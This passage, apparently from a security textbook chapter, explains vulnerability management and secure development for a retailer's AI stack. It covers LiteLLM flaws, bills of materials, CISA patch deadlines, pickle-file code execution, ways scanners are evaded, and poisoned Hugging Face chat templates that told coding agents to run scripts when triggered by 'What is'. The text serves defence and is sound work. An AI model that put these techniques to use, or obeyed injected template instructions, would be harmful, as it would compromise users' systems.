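4. **Fix or mitigate.** The organisation tests updates and installs them within a set time, starting with high-risk systems. If there is no update, it can disable the affected service, restrict network access, filter traffic or watch more closely for attacks.
5. **Verify.** A new scan confirms that the patch worked, and a log records every step.

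Verification should include testing the fix as well as checking the version number, because a patch may cover only part of a flaw. In 2024, the developers of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, fixed a flaw that let a caller send the gateway's requests and a stored provider key to an outside server. According to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*, the fix checked only the top level of a request, so the same instruction placed one level deeper kept working until 2026. Between April and June 2026, Zenity's decoy servers received 2,704 requests that used the deeper variant and 16 that used the route covered by the patch.

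### The software in an AI stack

Most parts of an AI stack (the software used to train and run a model) need the same vulnerability management cycle as other software, but several are awkward to fix.

| Part | What a flaw can allow | Why repair is awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework | A malicious data file or checkpoint runs code | An update can change training results, so engineers stay on old versions |
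| Inference server, which runs the model | A request runs code or uses up the memory | An update can change the model's answers |
| Gateway | A stranger uses or steals the provider keys | Staff may have to replace every stored key as well |
| Notebooks, web pages in which engineers write and run code | Anyone who reaches the page runs code with the engineer's rights | Engineers start them on their own, often outside the inventory |
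| Drivers for the processors | A program on a shared machine takes control of it | Driver and framework versions must match, and an update interrupts training |
| Model files | Loading the file runs code hidden in it | There may be no patched version, only a different file |

Attackers already exploit flaws in AI software. In early August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that the flaw let attackers run code on versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 without logging in. Later that month, Microsoft described intrusions through LiteLLM and two other tools, in which attackers stole credentials and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA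 Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

A company may also run one of these parts without having chosen it. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports a warning from the security company Check Point that many AI platforms and internal tools include LiteLLM. An inventory of the products that staff installed would therefore miss some copies of LiteLLM.

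### Bills of materials for software and for models

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, including their dependencies. *TAIBOM* (2025) traces the formal version to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2018. A scanner can compare the list with published CVEs and report the matches.

The list has to include the software that each component depends on, as a 2026 flaw in LiteLLM shows. CVE-2026-42271 let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's server. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that an attacker did not need a key if the server also had a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses to handle requests. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) notes that Starlette's flaw has its own CVE and its own fix. If the retailer's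 list contained LiteLLM but not Starlette, the security team would not see that an attacker without a key could exploit the LiteLLM flaw.

An AI bill of materials adds a record of what went into a model. The fields in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) include the model's purpose, licences, hardware requirements, test datasets and evaluation results. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) also identifies the model by a hash of its file, so the retailer could check that the file on its server is the one it approved. The data entries, like a field in the retailer's asset inventory, record what the model was made from.

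Much of this information is missing for downloaded models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate bills of materials for the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The bills of materials scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. All included the model's name and version, but only 39% listed any datasets and about 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful.

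Some of the gaps may come from the generator. Several fields, including intended use, were empty for every model, although some developers describe intended use in the text that accompanies a model. A person reading that text would probably find more than the software did, but a scanner can use only the machine-readable fields. The retailer can't fill in its base model's training data by guessing, but it can complete the entry for its own fine-tuned model because it chose the tickets.

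The dataset entries are also less useful to a scanner than the software entries. No public list of poisoned datasets or tampered weights is as widely used as CVE, so staff must follow the news about the datasets and models they depend on.

### What kinds of flaws AI software has

Most published flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories for terms connected with large language models. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 software packages. The 84 packages whose main purpose was running or managing language models accounted for 226 of the advisories.

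The most frequent weakness was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code (24 cases). Command injection and unsafe deserialization followed, with 22 cases each. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds an object from a file or message and runs any code an attacker has hidden in it. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the team collected the data.

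Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 advisories and classified them by how the flaw exposed a system, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP. An advisory could fall into several categories:

- 44 involved the supply chain, such as a vulnerable plug-in or library
- 20 involved a model with too much power to act
- 18 involved prompt injection

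Categories overlapped in 37 of the 100. In a typical chain, an attacker puts text in the prompt, the model copies it into a tool's input, and the tool passes it unchecked to a program that runs commands. The tool contains an old kind of coding error, but the attacker reaches it through the model.

The sample probably undercounts prompt injection, because people file advisories about software packages. If a model follows instructions in a malicious email and no package is faulty, there may be no advisory to file.

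Other samples give a different ranking. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the packages that language-model projects rely on. Flaws that let an attacker crash or overload a program were the most common, with 206 cases in machine-learning packages, where memory errors were also frequent. These packages include the numerical software underneath the applications, much of it written in languages prone to memory errors, which may explain the different ranking. The median flaw existed for 4.7 years before anyone disclosed it.

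Flaws that involve the model are fewer than other flaws but tend to be more severe. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 51.2% of flaws in which the model takes part in the attack had the highest severity rating, a much larger share than among other flaws in the same kind of software or in conventional software. The retailer can therefore rely on ordinary scanning for most known flaws, but should manually review each place where the model's output reaches a tool.

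### How LiteLLM accepted a failed login

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), published in September, presents Wiz's research on LiteLLM, a gateway that Wiz finds in about a third of cloud environments. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the gateway's code for places where user input could run as a program.

They found that one part of LiteLLM accepted any login token. This part handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A request to it can carry either a LiteLLM key or a token from another service, such as GitHub. LiteLLM is supposed to pass the other service's token on for that service to check.

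In CVE-2026-59822, LiteLLM first checked the token as if it were one of its own keys. If the check failed, the software raised an error. The error-handling code then treated the token as another service's, created an empty user record and continued as though the login had succeeded. It never checked whether the token belonged to any service, so even a single letter worked as a token.

An intruder could then use any tool that the organisation had opened to all its key holders. If the retailer had connected its order database in this way, a stranger could have looked up customers' orders. The retailer's own login test would probably have missed this, because the main login rejects wrong passwords. The MCP part had separate login code, which also needed testing with a false token.

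The second flaw, CVE-2026-59821, let an administrator run code with full control of the server's container, the isolated environment in which the gateway runs. Administrators can write their own prompt filters in Python. LiteLLM restricted this code when they tested a filter but not when they registered it. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) points out that an attacker could not combine the two flaws, because the false token gave access to tools but not to administrator functions.

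### Unsafe defaults and what a scanner finds

An attacker could become an administrator more easily. LiteLLM has a master key that gives full control, and its installation guides use the same example key throughout. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted this key. Of these, 191 required no key at all, and the other 103 used the example key from the guides. On versions before 1.82.0, an attacker with this access could also use the second flaw to run code with a single request.

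CVE-2026-59822 is a vulnerability because the code let in people its own rules should have kept out. The example key is an unsafe default because the software works as designed but stays open until someone changes the setting. An update removes the vulnerability but leaves the default in place. According to Expert Insights, Wiz said in September that two common installation methods for LiteLLM still included the example key.

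Some cases are hard to classify. LiteLLM used to make every visitor an administrator if nobody had set up authentication. That behaviour received no CVE, but the developers changed it when they fixed CVE-2026-59821. LiteLLM also lets administrators forward requests to any address, including the internal address where a cloud server gets its credentials. This counts as intended behaviour, so it has no CVE or fix. The developers of Ray, a system for spreading AI work across many machines, disputed a CVE on similar grounds.

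A scanner that compares version numbers with CVEs finds the vulnerability but not the default:

| | Version before 1.84.0 | Version 1.84.0 or later |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer's own master key** | Scanner reports CVE-2026-59822; strangers can reach some tools | Scanner reports nothing; this route is closed |
| **Example master key** | Scanner reports CVE-2026-59822; strangers can be administrators | Scanner reports nothing; strangers can be administrators |

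The bottom right cell is the dangerous one because a fully updated gateway with a clean report can still be open to everyone. A scanner that sends requests over the network can find the example key only if it can reach the gateway and someone has written a test that tries the key. The retailer can write such a test in a few lines of code. Each week, the test would call both the main login and the MCP part of the gateway with no key, the example key and a random key, and raise an alert unless the gateway refused every call.

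In ISO 27001, the example key belongs mainly under 8.9 (Configuration management) and 5.17 (Authentication information), whose guidance is to change default passwords after installation. A team that relies only on 8.8 to protect against known weaknesses will overlook the key. The component list should also include the scanner, since it often has wide access and attackers compromised one scanner, Trivy, in 2026.

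### Whether a model's weakness is a vulnerability

The flaws discussed so far are in ordinary software, but models also have weaknesses of their own. These can include prompt injection, jailbreaks (a user gets the model to break its rules) and backdoors (someone has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase). It is unclear whether control 8.8 covers these weaknesses.

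ISO/IEC 27002 defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that a threat can exploit. A model is an asset and attackers exploit all three weaknesses, so each counts as a vulnerability. Organisations can also handle them much like software flaws. The retailer could accept reports of successful jailbreaks, rate each by the harm it could do in the chat, assign it an owner and run a fixed set of 400 attack prompts against every new version. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, went through much the same process, from report and severity score to fix.

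The objection is that the last two steps of the cycle do not work for a model. No patch removes prompt injection, because the model still cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but the next round of fine-tuning may weaken this resistance, so a weakness fixed in version 8 can return in version 9.

Verification is also weaker. Even if 300 attack prompts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who made 300 independent attempts at a 1% success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would do better, since they learn from each failure and aren't limited to the retailer's list.

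The CVE system mostly avoids the problem by assigning identifiers to products. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-59822, lists a vendor (BerriAI), a product (litellm) and the affected versions (before 1.84.0). A jailbreak weakness shared by nearly every language model has no comparable entry, because it does not belong to a single vendor and no version fixes it. EchoLeak's CVE likewise covers a product, Copilot. Microsoft blocked the route EchoLeak used to take data out of Copilot, but did not make the model immune to instructions in emails.

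This practice gives responsibility to the product's maker, who can check what the model sends to its tools even if nobody can repair the model. However, if ten products contain the same easily manipulated model, there may be ten CVEs or none, depending on who looked. A scanner that reads the retailer's AI bill of materials will usually find nothing listed against the base model, which is little evidence that the model is safe. Shifat and colleagues also found that advisories have no field to record that a model was involved, so a security team cannot filter for such cases.

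*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a security company in Cyprus identified software vulnerabilities and model threats separately when preparing its monitoring product for the Act. The product uses a language model to choose responses to attacks. One scanner listed the product's components, and another looked up their CVEs. The team's three established methods for identifying threats did not cover prompt manipulation or unsafe actions by the model, so the team took these threats from a separate set of AI controls and entered them in the risk register with their own safeguards.

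The retailer should do the same, whatever it calls these weaknesses, because Clause 6 requires it to assess risks to its information even where 8.8 does not clearly apply. Each weakness can go in the same register as the software flaws, with an owner and a severity but no option to mark it "fixed". For prompt injection, the entry should record what limits the damage, such as the payments system's own check of the delivery record, and when staff last tested that limit.

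A backdoor comes closest to an ordinary vulnerability. It sits in a particular file, which the retailer can identify by its hash and replace with a clean version from another source. But it is hard to discover, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

### How quickly to repair

AI has made it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws. LiteLLM received at least five CVEs in 2026, and Wiz found two of them with Claude Code's help. If flaws in AI projects' packages typically go undiscovered for years, such tools could find many more. CISA (2026) warned in June that AI may also shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code, and a model can help them do this.

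Repair was already slowing down in 2025, when organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full repair was 43 days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, quotes these figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as more flaws or smaller security teams.

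In response, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It gives US federal civilian agencies a deadline for each flaw. The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or partial control. The table combines the 16 outcomes listed in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

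| In KEV catalogue | Automatable | Control gained | System not public | System public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
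| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with a check for intruders | 3 days, with a check for intruders |

The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most newer flaws in the KEV catalogue, wherever the system was. The new directive is stricter for the worst cases and more lenient for many others. Tenable reports that in CISA's first analysis of one large agency, 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

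CISA rated the LiteLLM login flaw as automatable, with partial control. When the flaw entered the KEV catalogue, the table's deadline for fixing it fell from 14 days to three for a public gateway, and from 60 days to 14 for a gateway that only the company's own network can reach. Taking a gateway off the public internet therefore gives the company more time to fix the flaw, as well as reducing the risk.

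But CISA did not add the LiteLLM flaw to its KEV catalogue until 2 September 2026, 57 days after Wiz's decoy servers recorded an attack. LiteLLM's developers had released the fix in April, and the CVE appeared on 8 July, the day after the attack. On 9 July, CISA's entry in the CVE record still listed no known exploitation. A company that read LiteLLM's release notes and updated within a month would have been safe from this flaw, while one that waited for the CVE would have been too late for the first attackers. For software as exposed as a gateway, the retailer should therefore count its update deadline from the day the fix is released.

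The directive's full deadlines bind agencies from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, has made matching rules mandatory by the same date. Private companies outside these programmes have no such duty. The law firm Wiley calls the deadlines close to unrealistic in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. It also notes that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch.

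Control 8.8 lets the organisation set the deadline, so the retailer could still use the table as a starting point. The retailer would have to add a row for flaws without a patch, which could require staff to restrict or switch off the affected function within the same number of days. Model weaknesses would also need their own rule, because setting a deadline does not make them repairable.

### Testing an update before release

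A short deadline for updates leaves less time to test them, and AI systems need more testing than most because their failures can be harder to notice. If an update breaks the payments system, people notice because refunds stop. After an update to a model, or to the library that runs it, the chat may still respond promptly but give more wrong answers.

A new version of the inference server might change the order of its calculations or how it presents the system prompt to the model. The model chooses each word from a set of probabilities, so a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. A new model can differ in larger ways, such as writing refund requests in a format that the payments system rejects, or following instructions in a ticket that the old model ignored.

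The retailer therefore needs regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. It could run its evaluation set of 500 labelled tickets through both versions. Suppose the old version handles 460 correctly (92%) and the new one 445 (89%). Staff compare the results ticket by ticket and find that the new version corrected 10 old mistakes and made 25 new ones. If the versions were equally good, each of these 35 changes would be as likely to be a correction as a new mistake, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The decline is probably real, and staff can look for its cause in the 25 new mistakes. If all 25 concern returns from abroad, for example, the retailer could send those questions to a person and still install the update.

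The 400 attack prompts belong in the same test, because an update that fixes a flaw in the software could make the model easier to manipulate. If software can mark the results, all 900 prompts take 45 minutes at three seconds each. If a person has to mark the 500 ticket answers at two minutes each, the marking takes about 17 hours. The retailer should therefore set up automatic marking before an urgent patch arrives.

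It can also take an urgent protective measure before installing the update. For the LiteLLM flaw, staff could have switched off the MCP part on the first day, tested the new version overnight and installed it on the second. A gateway should pass questions and answers through unchanged, so staff can focus its tests on logins, keys and log entries. An update to the inference server needs the full set of tests. If the update fails them, staff can keep the old version in use for a while behind tighter network limits, with the risk owner's agreement.

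The retailer may not control when the commercial provider updates its model. Even an improvement, if made without notice, is an untested update for the retailer. The retailer can ask in its contract (5.20) for a fixed model version and advance notice of that version's withdrawal, and run the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

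## Secure development for code, training data and model files

The retailer has to control changes made by its own staff as well as updates from suppliers. Staff rewrite the ticket software, edit the system prompt, correct labels and fine-tune new versions of the model. Controls 8.25 to 8.33 cover this work.

| Control | What it covers | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 Secure development life cycle | Security rules for every stage of development | Each fine-tuning project has a security reviewer |
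| 8.26 Application security requirements | Security needs, written down before building or buying | "A customer can read only her own orders" |
| 8.27 Secure architecture and engineering principles | The design of the system | The payments system checks each refund itself |
| 8.28 Secure coding | Ways of writing code that avoid known weaknesses | No program runs the model's output as a command |
| 8.29 Security testing | Tests of new and changed systems before release | Login tests and attack prompts |
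| 8.30 Outsourced development | Oversight of outside developers | Excluded, because the retailer commissions no software |
| 8.31 Separation of environments | Keeping development, test and production apart | Engineers cannot change the live chat from a test server |
| 8.32 Change management | Approval and recording of changes | A second person approves a new system prompt |
| 8.33 Test information | Choice and protection of the data used in tests | Real tickets in the evaluation set |

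Controls 8.28, 8.29, 8.31, 8.32 and 8.33 need the most rethinking for machine learning. Developers usually apply them to code, but much of a model's behaviour comes from training data and model files.

### What NIST's AI supplement adds

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a general guide to secure development. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024, SP 800-218A) is a supplement that extends it to AI.

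The supplement adds a practice for checking training and test data before use. Developers should look for tampering and poisoned examples, record where the data came from, and note which data have no known source. They should also include adversarial examples, which imitate attacks, in this data. Other additions call for protecting datasets and model weights from unauthorised access and changes, and for monitoring how software behaves in development environments. The supplement also recommends retesting a model after retraining or when developers add a new data source, and deciding in advance when to withdraw it or return to an earlier version.

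The supplement excludes deployment and operation, so the retailer needs other guidance for its gateway and refund account. Its priorities are also debatable, because it rates checks on acquired models as high priority but mentions safer file formats only as something to consider, under a low-priority task. Some model files can run an attacker's code as soon as a program opens them, so the retailer should give safer formats a higher priority.

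The supplement also does not specify which ISO 27001 Annex A control each practice supports. NIST plans to map its own catalogue of security controls to the supplement, but its *COSAiS Use Cases* still listed that work as pending in January 2026. Microsoft has published guidance that applies ISO 27001 controls to each stage of an AI system, but it uses the 2013 edition of the standard.

### Changes outside the code

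Suppose the retailer reviews every change to its code but nothing else. A labelling contractor misreads the returns policy and marks 300 refunds for worn-out mattresses as correct. The next fine-tuned model recommends such refunds, and an engineer can't find the cause in the code's history.

A change to the system prompt can take effect even faster. If a manager replaces "offer a refund if the delivery record shows damage" with "offer a refund if the customer reports damage", that is much like deleting a check from a program.

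Configuration also affects a model's security. Most chat models come with a chat template, a short script that arranges the system prompt, the user's question and earlier messages in the format the model expects. When the security company Pillar Security tested a hardened template together with a safety-oriented system prompt, refusals of jailbreak attempts improved by an average of 12.5% across seven models, with no change to the weights.

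Data, prompts, configuration and weights therefore each need a version number, a reviewer and a way to restore earlier versions. For datasets, Microsoft recommends recording a cryptographic hash, then requiring management approval and a new hash for every change. If 300 labels change in a dataset of 50,000 tickets, the reviewer can read a list of those changes instead of rereading every ticket. For a prompt, the reviewer can compare the old and new wording alongside the test results for both.

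The retailer also needs a release record that lists the exact versions running together. Suppose a release consists of code, weights, system prompt, chat template, retrieval index and gateway settings. If each has an old and a new version, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the retailer has probably tested only the all-old and all-new ones. An engineer who restores only the old weights during an emergency may create an untested combination, so it is safer to restore the whole release. The retailer should also keep the previous weights ready to load, because retraining takes days. Restoring them will not recover refunds that the faulty version has already paid.

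Full review would be too slow for some edits, such as a notice about a delivery strike that starts today. The retailer could approve a few standard notices in advance and let support managers fill in only the date and region. Any other change to the prompt would go through the normal process.

### How loading a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how an attacker can abuse this:

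1. An instruction called GLOBAL imports a function by name. In an ordinary model file, this might be a function that rebuilds a table of weights. The attacker's file imports posix.system, which runs operating-system commands.
2. The file supplies the attacker's command as text.
3. An instruction called REDUCE calls the function with that text, and the command runs.
4. Further instructions can rebuild a working model, and STOP returns it to the program.

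The command runs while the file loads, with the permissions of the program that opened it. If the retailer's training job loads the base model this way, the attacker can read every labelled ticket, and the model may still pass all its tests.

Pickle files are still common on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company that refuses all pickle files will therefore have to convert some legitimate models or do without them.

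The safetensors format stores no executable instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* describes a file with a header of at most 100 megabytes that lists the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights), followed by the numbers themselves. The file cannot import or call functions, so loading it cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights or a malicious script in the same folder.

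Converting a model file carries its own risk because the converter generally has to open the old file first, which is the dangerous step. In its audit of the safetensors library, *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), Trail of Bits found that an attacker could run code through the tool for converting PyTorch files. The retailer should convert files on an isolated machine that holds no keys or customer data.

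Another option is a restricted loader, which opens pickle files but permits only functions on an approved list. Such loaders can also block harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that one of them, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' evaluation.

### What file scanners miss

A scanner inspects a pickle file without loading it and typically looks for the names of dangerous functions. Attackers can evade it by making the file hard to read. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that opened a connection to an attacker's server. Their creator had compressed them in an unusual format and broken the pickle partway through. Python would run the malicious instructions before reaching the break, but Hugging Face's scanner reported only an error. The models apparently stayed online for more than eight months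 before Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

Qin and colleagues found further gaps in three widely used scanners. None could scan seven test files whose packaging hid the pickle from the scanners but not from the software that loads models. The researchers also built two files that exploit a lookup table pickles can use to refer to functions by number. Each file first changes the table so that a harmless-looking number leads to a function that runs commands. One scanner, ModelScan, read both files and reported nothing wrong.

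Scanners also raise false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 benign models it successfully scanned, about 25%. All 21 files in the researchers' sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless. Staff who see this many false alarms may start approving flagged files without checking them.

The researchers' scanner, DITTO, traces what a file would do without running the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to assess how the file uses each suspicious function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. If the benchmark's false-alarm rates held for the 9,544 pickle-based files in their survey, PickleScan would raise about 2,400 false alarms and DITTO about 67. However, the benchmark covers only attacks the researchers knew about, and an attacker could include text in the file to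 mislead the language model. The retailer would do better to accept only safetensors files where it can, and use scanning as a second check.

### Malicious files in public repositories

Counts of unsafe models on Hugging Face differ greatly. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported that the company had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. These were a scanner's findings, so the number of actual attacks could be far smaller. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them.

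All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. Like safetensors, GGUF stores data instead of instructions for rebuilding objects, but the file also carries the chat template. In two of the models, the attacker had placed a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that on 26 November the attacker updated the template so that the model began every reply with a command for unpacking and running the trojan. People who had downloaded the model earlier had the trojan but not the updated template that produced this command.

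The other three models targeted coding agents that can run commands. Their templates contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one malicious file still available that day on Ollama, another source of models.

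Switching to safetensors would have stopped only part of this. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, cites a warning from Spectrum Security that safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of the file, but that attackers can still tamper with the separate chat settings file. The retailer should therefore review the template as code and pin its exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Pillar Security notes that anyone who reads a template can spot injected logic, but that developers do not yet treat templates as security-relevant code.

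Attacks can come through a repository's scripts or web pages instead of its model file. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a copy of an OpenAI release that included a script, loader.py, which installed password-stealing software. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but that figure was probably inflated, and a high download count is poor evidence that a repository is safe. At the end of November, the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages and 201 model repositories that were part of a campaign to trick people into pasting a malicious command, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Scanning the model weights would not have detected either attack.

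### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a secret key. The retailer recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it with the developer's public key. If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since someone with the secret key signed them.

The person behind the trojan models could have signed them and every check would have passed, so the signature does not show that the files are safe. The retailer must therefore decide in advance whose key it expects and get the public key from a trustworthy source. Even then, an attacker who takes over the developer's release process may be able to publish a malicious version with a valid signature.

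The signature should also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the template and any scripts. A signature on the weights alone would still be valid after someone had replaced the template. Signatures on old versions also stay valid, so the model server should check that a version is both signed and currently approved in the registry. Otherwise, an attacker could redeploy an old version with a known backdoor.

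A provenance record describes how a model was made, much like the retailer's training records. Ideally, the training system produces and signs it automatically, so an engineer cannot quietly leave out a dataset. The signature protects the record from later changes, but the record can still be wrong if an attacker controlled the system that produced it.

Outsiders can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the hashes. This rarely works for a large model, because retraining is expensive and small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights from the same data. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot fully track how a model's weights were produced, and recommend documenting the parts that secure development practices do not cover.

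### Training on production data

Control 8.31, as quoted in AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.31*, requires that "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." Control 8.33 requires the organisation to select, protect and manage test information appropriately. Developers of an ordinary program can often satisfy both controls by working with invented records, but a support model is trained on what real customers wrote.

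The retailer could mask the tickets before they leave production. This keeps the customers' phrasing and removes most names and numbers, but some personal details will remain. Masking can also remove information the model needs. If the software replaces every date with a placeholder, the model cannot learn that a complaint on day 31 falls outside a 30-day returns period. Replacing the dates with "day 0" and "day 31" would preserve the interval.

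Synthetic tickets, which software generates to resemble real ones, are safer for engineers to handle. They work well for checking that the training script runs or that the chat rejects a malformed order number. They are weaker as training data because the generator tends to produce only the complaints its designers thought of. A generator trained on real tickets may also reproduce some of them, so the retailer cannot assume that its output is free of personal data.

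The remaining option is to train on real data in an environment with production-level protection. The wording of 8.31 permits this because it requires separate environments but does not limit real data to one of them. NIST's supplement includes model training environments among those that developers should protect, and Microsoft suggests a "secure intermediary environment" for data that cannot move into development.

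The retailer can combine the three. Engineers write and debug code with synthetic tickets. The reviewed code then runs on masked real tickets in a closed training environment with no internet access, and only the weights and a short list of test scores leave it. The main drawback is slower debugging. If a run fails on an unusual ticket, the engineer has to request access to it or reproduce the fault with a synthetic one.

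The retailer needs to decide separately how long to keep each copy of the data. Microsoft recommends keeping a complete copy of the data used to train every model, while High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information* recommends deleting test data immediately after use. The retailer could keep the training data in the closed environment while the model is in service and delete the copies made for individual tests. It would still have to apply customers' erasure requests to the training data, so it may not be able to keep a complete copy for every old model.

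### Release tests for a model

Control 8.29 is easy to apply to a login page, which should reject a wrong password every time. A model may handle the same question well one time and badly the next, so the retailer has to decide what counts as passing the test.

Suppose it puts 1,000 typical customer questions to the model, and none of the answers reveals another customer's details. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

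0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 200,000 requests a day, a 0.3% rate would still mean 600 leaks a day. The retailer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000.

Repeating the test until a version of the model passes weakens the result. If ten versions each have a failure rate of 0.3%, and so about a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The retailer should set the threshold before testing and use new questions for the final check.

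The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask, but an attacker chooses questions deliberately. Suppose a backdoor makes the model reveal its instructions whenever a message contains three particular nonsense words. A thousand ordinary questions will almost certainly miss it, so the measured failure rate will be zero even though the attack works every time for someone who knows the words. Testing more ordinary questions would make the estimate for ordinary customers more precise, but the retailer would learn little about this attacker.

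Human testers who change their approach after each failure imitate a real attack more closely, but they can't try everything either, so the retailer should also test what happens when the model fails. In a test environment, it can replace the model with a short program that always makes the worst request, such as reading a neighbour's order or refunding $10,000. The orders and payments systems should refuse every time. These tests have a clear pass or fail result, and a single failure should block the release. For the model's own answers, the retailer can set a maximum failure rate that the risk owner accepts.

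### Reviewing code written by AI

NIST's supplement doesn't distinguish between human-written and AI-written code, because developers should check all code before using it. That check is a sensible minimum. The open databases at Moltbook and on many Lovable sites in 2026 suggest that some developers skip it when a tool produces working software from a description. Neither case includes a comparison with similar human-written applications, so they don't show that AI writes less secure code than people.

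Moltbook worked normally for its users, and its main fault was a missing rule. A reviewer who reads code line by line may approve every line and not notice that a rule is missing. The reviewer should therefore start from the security requirements (8.26) and check that the code enforces each one. If the requirement is "a customer can read only her own orders", the reviewer should find the check and try to get past it from another account.

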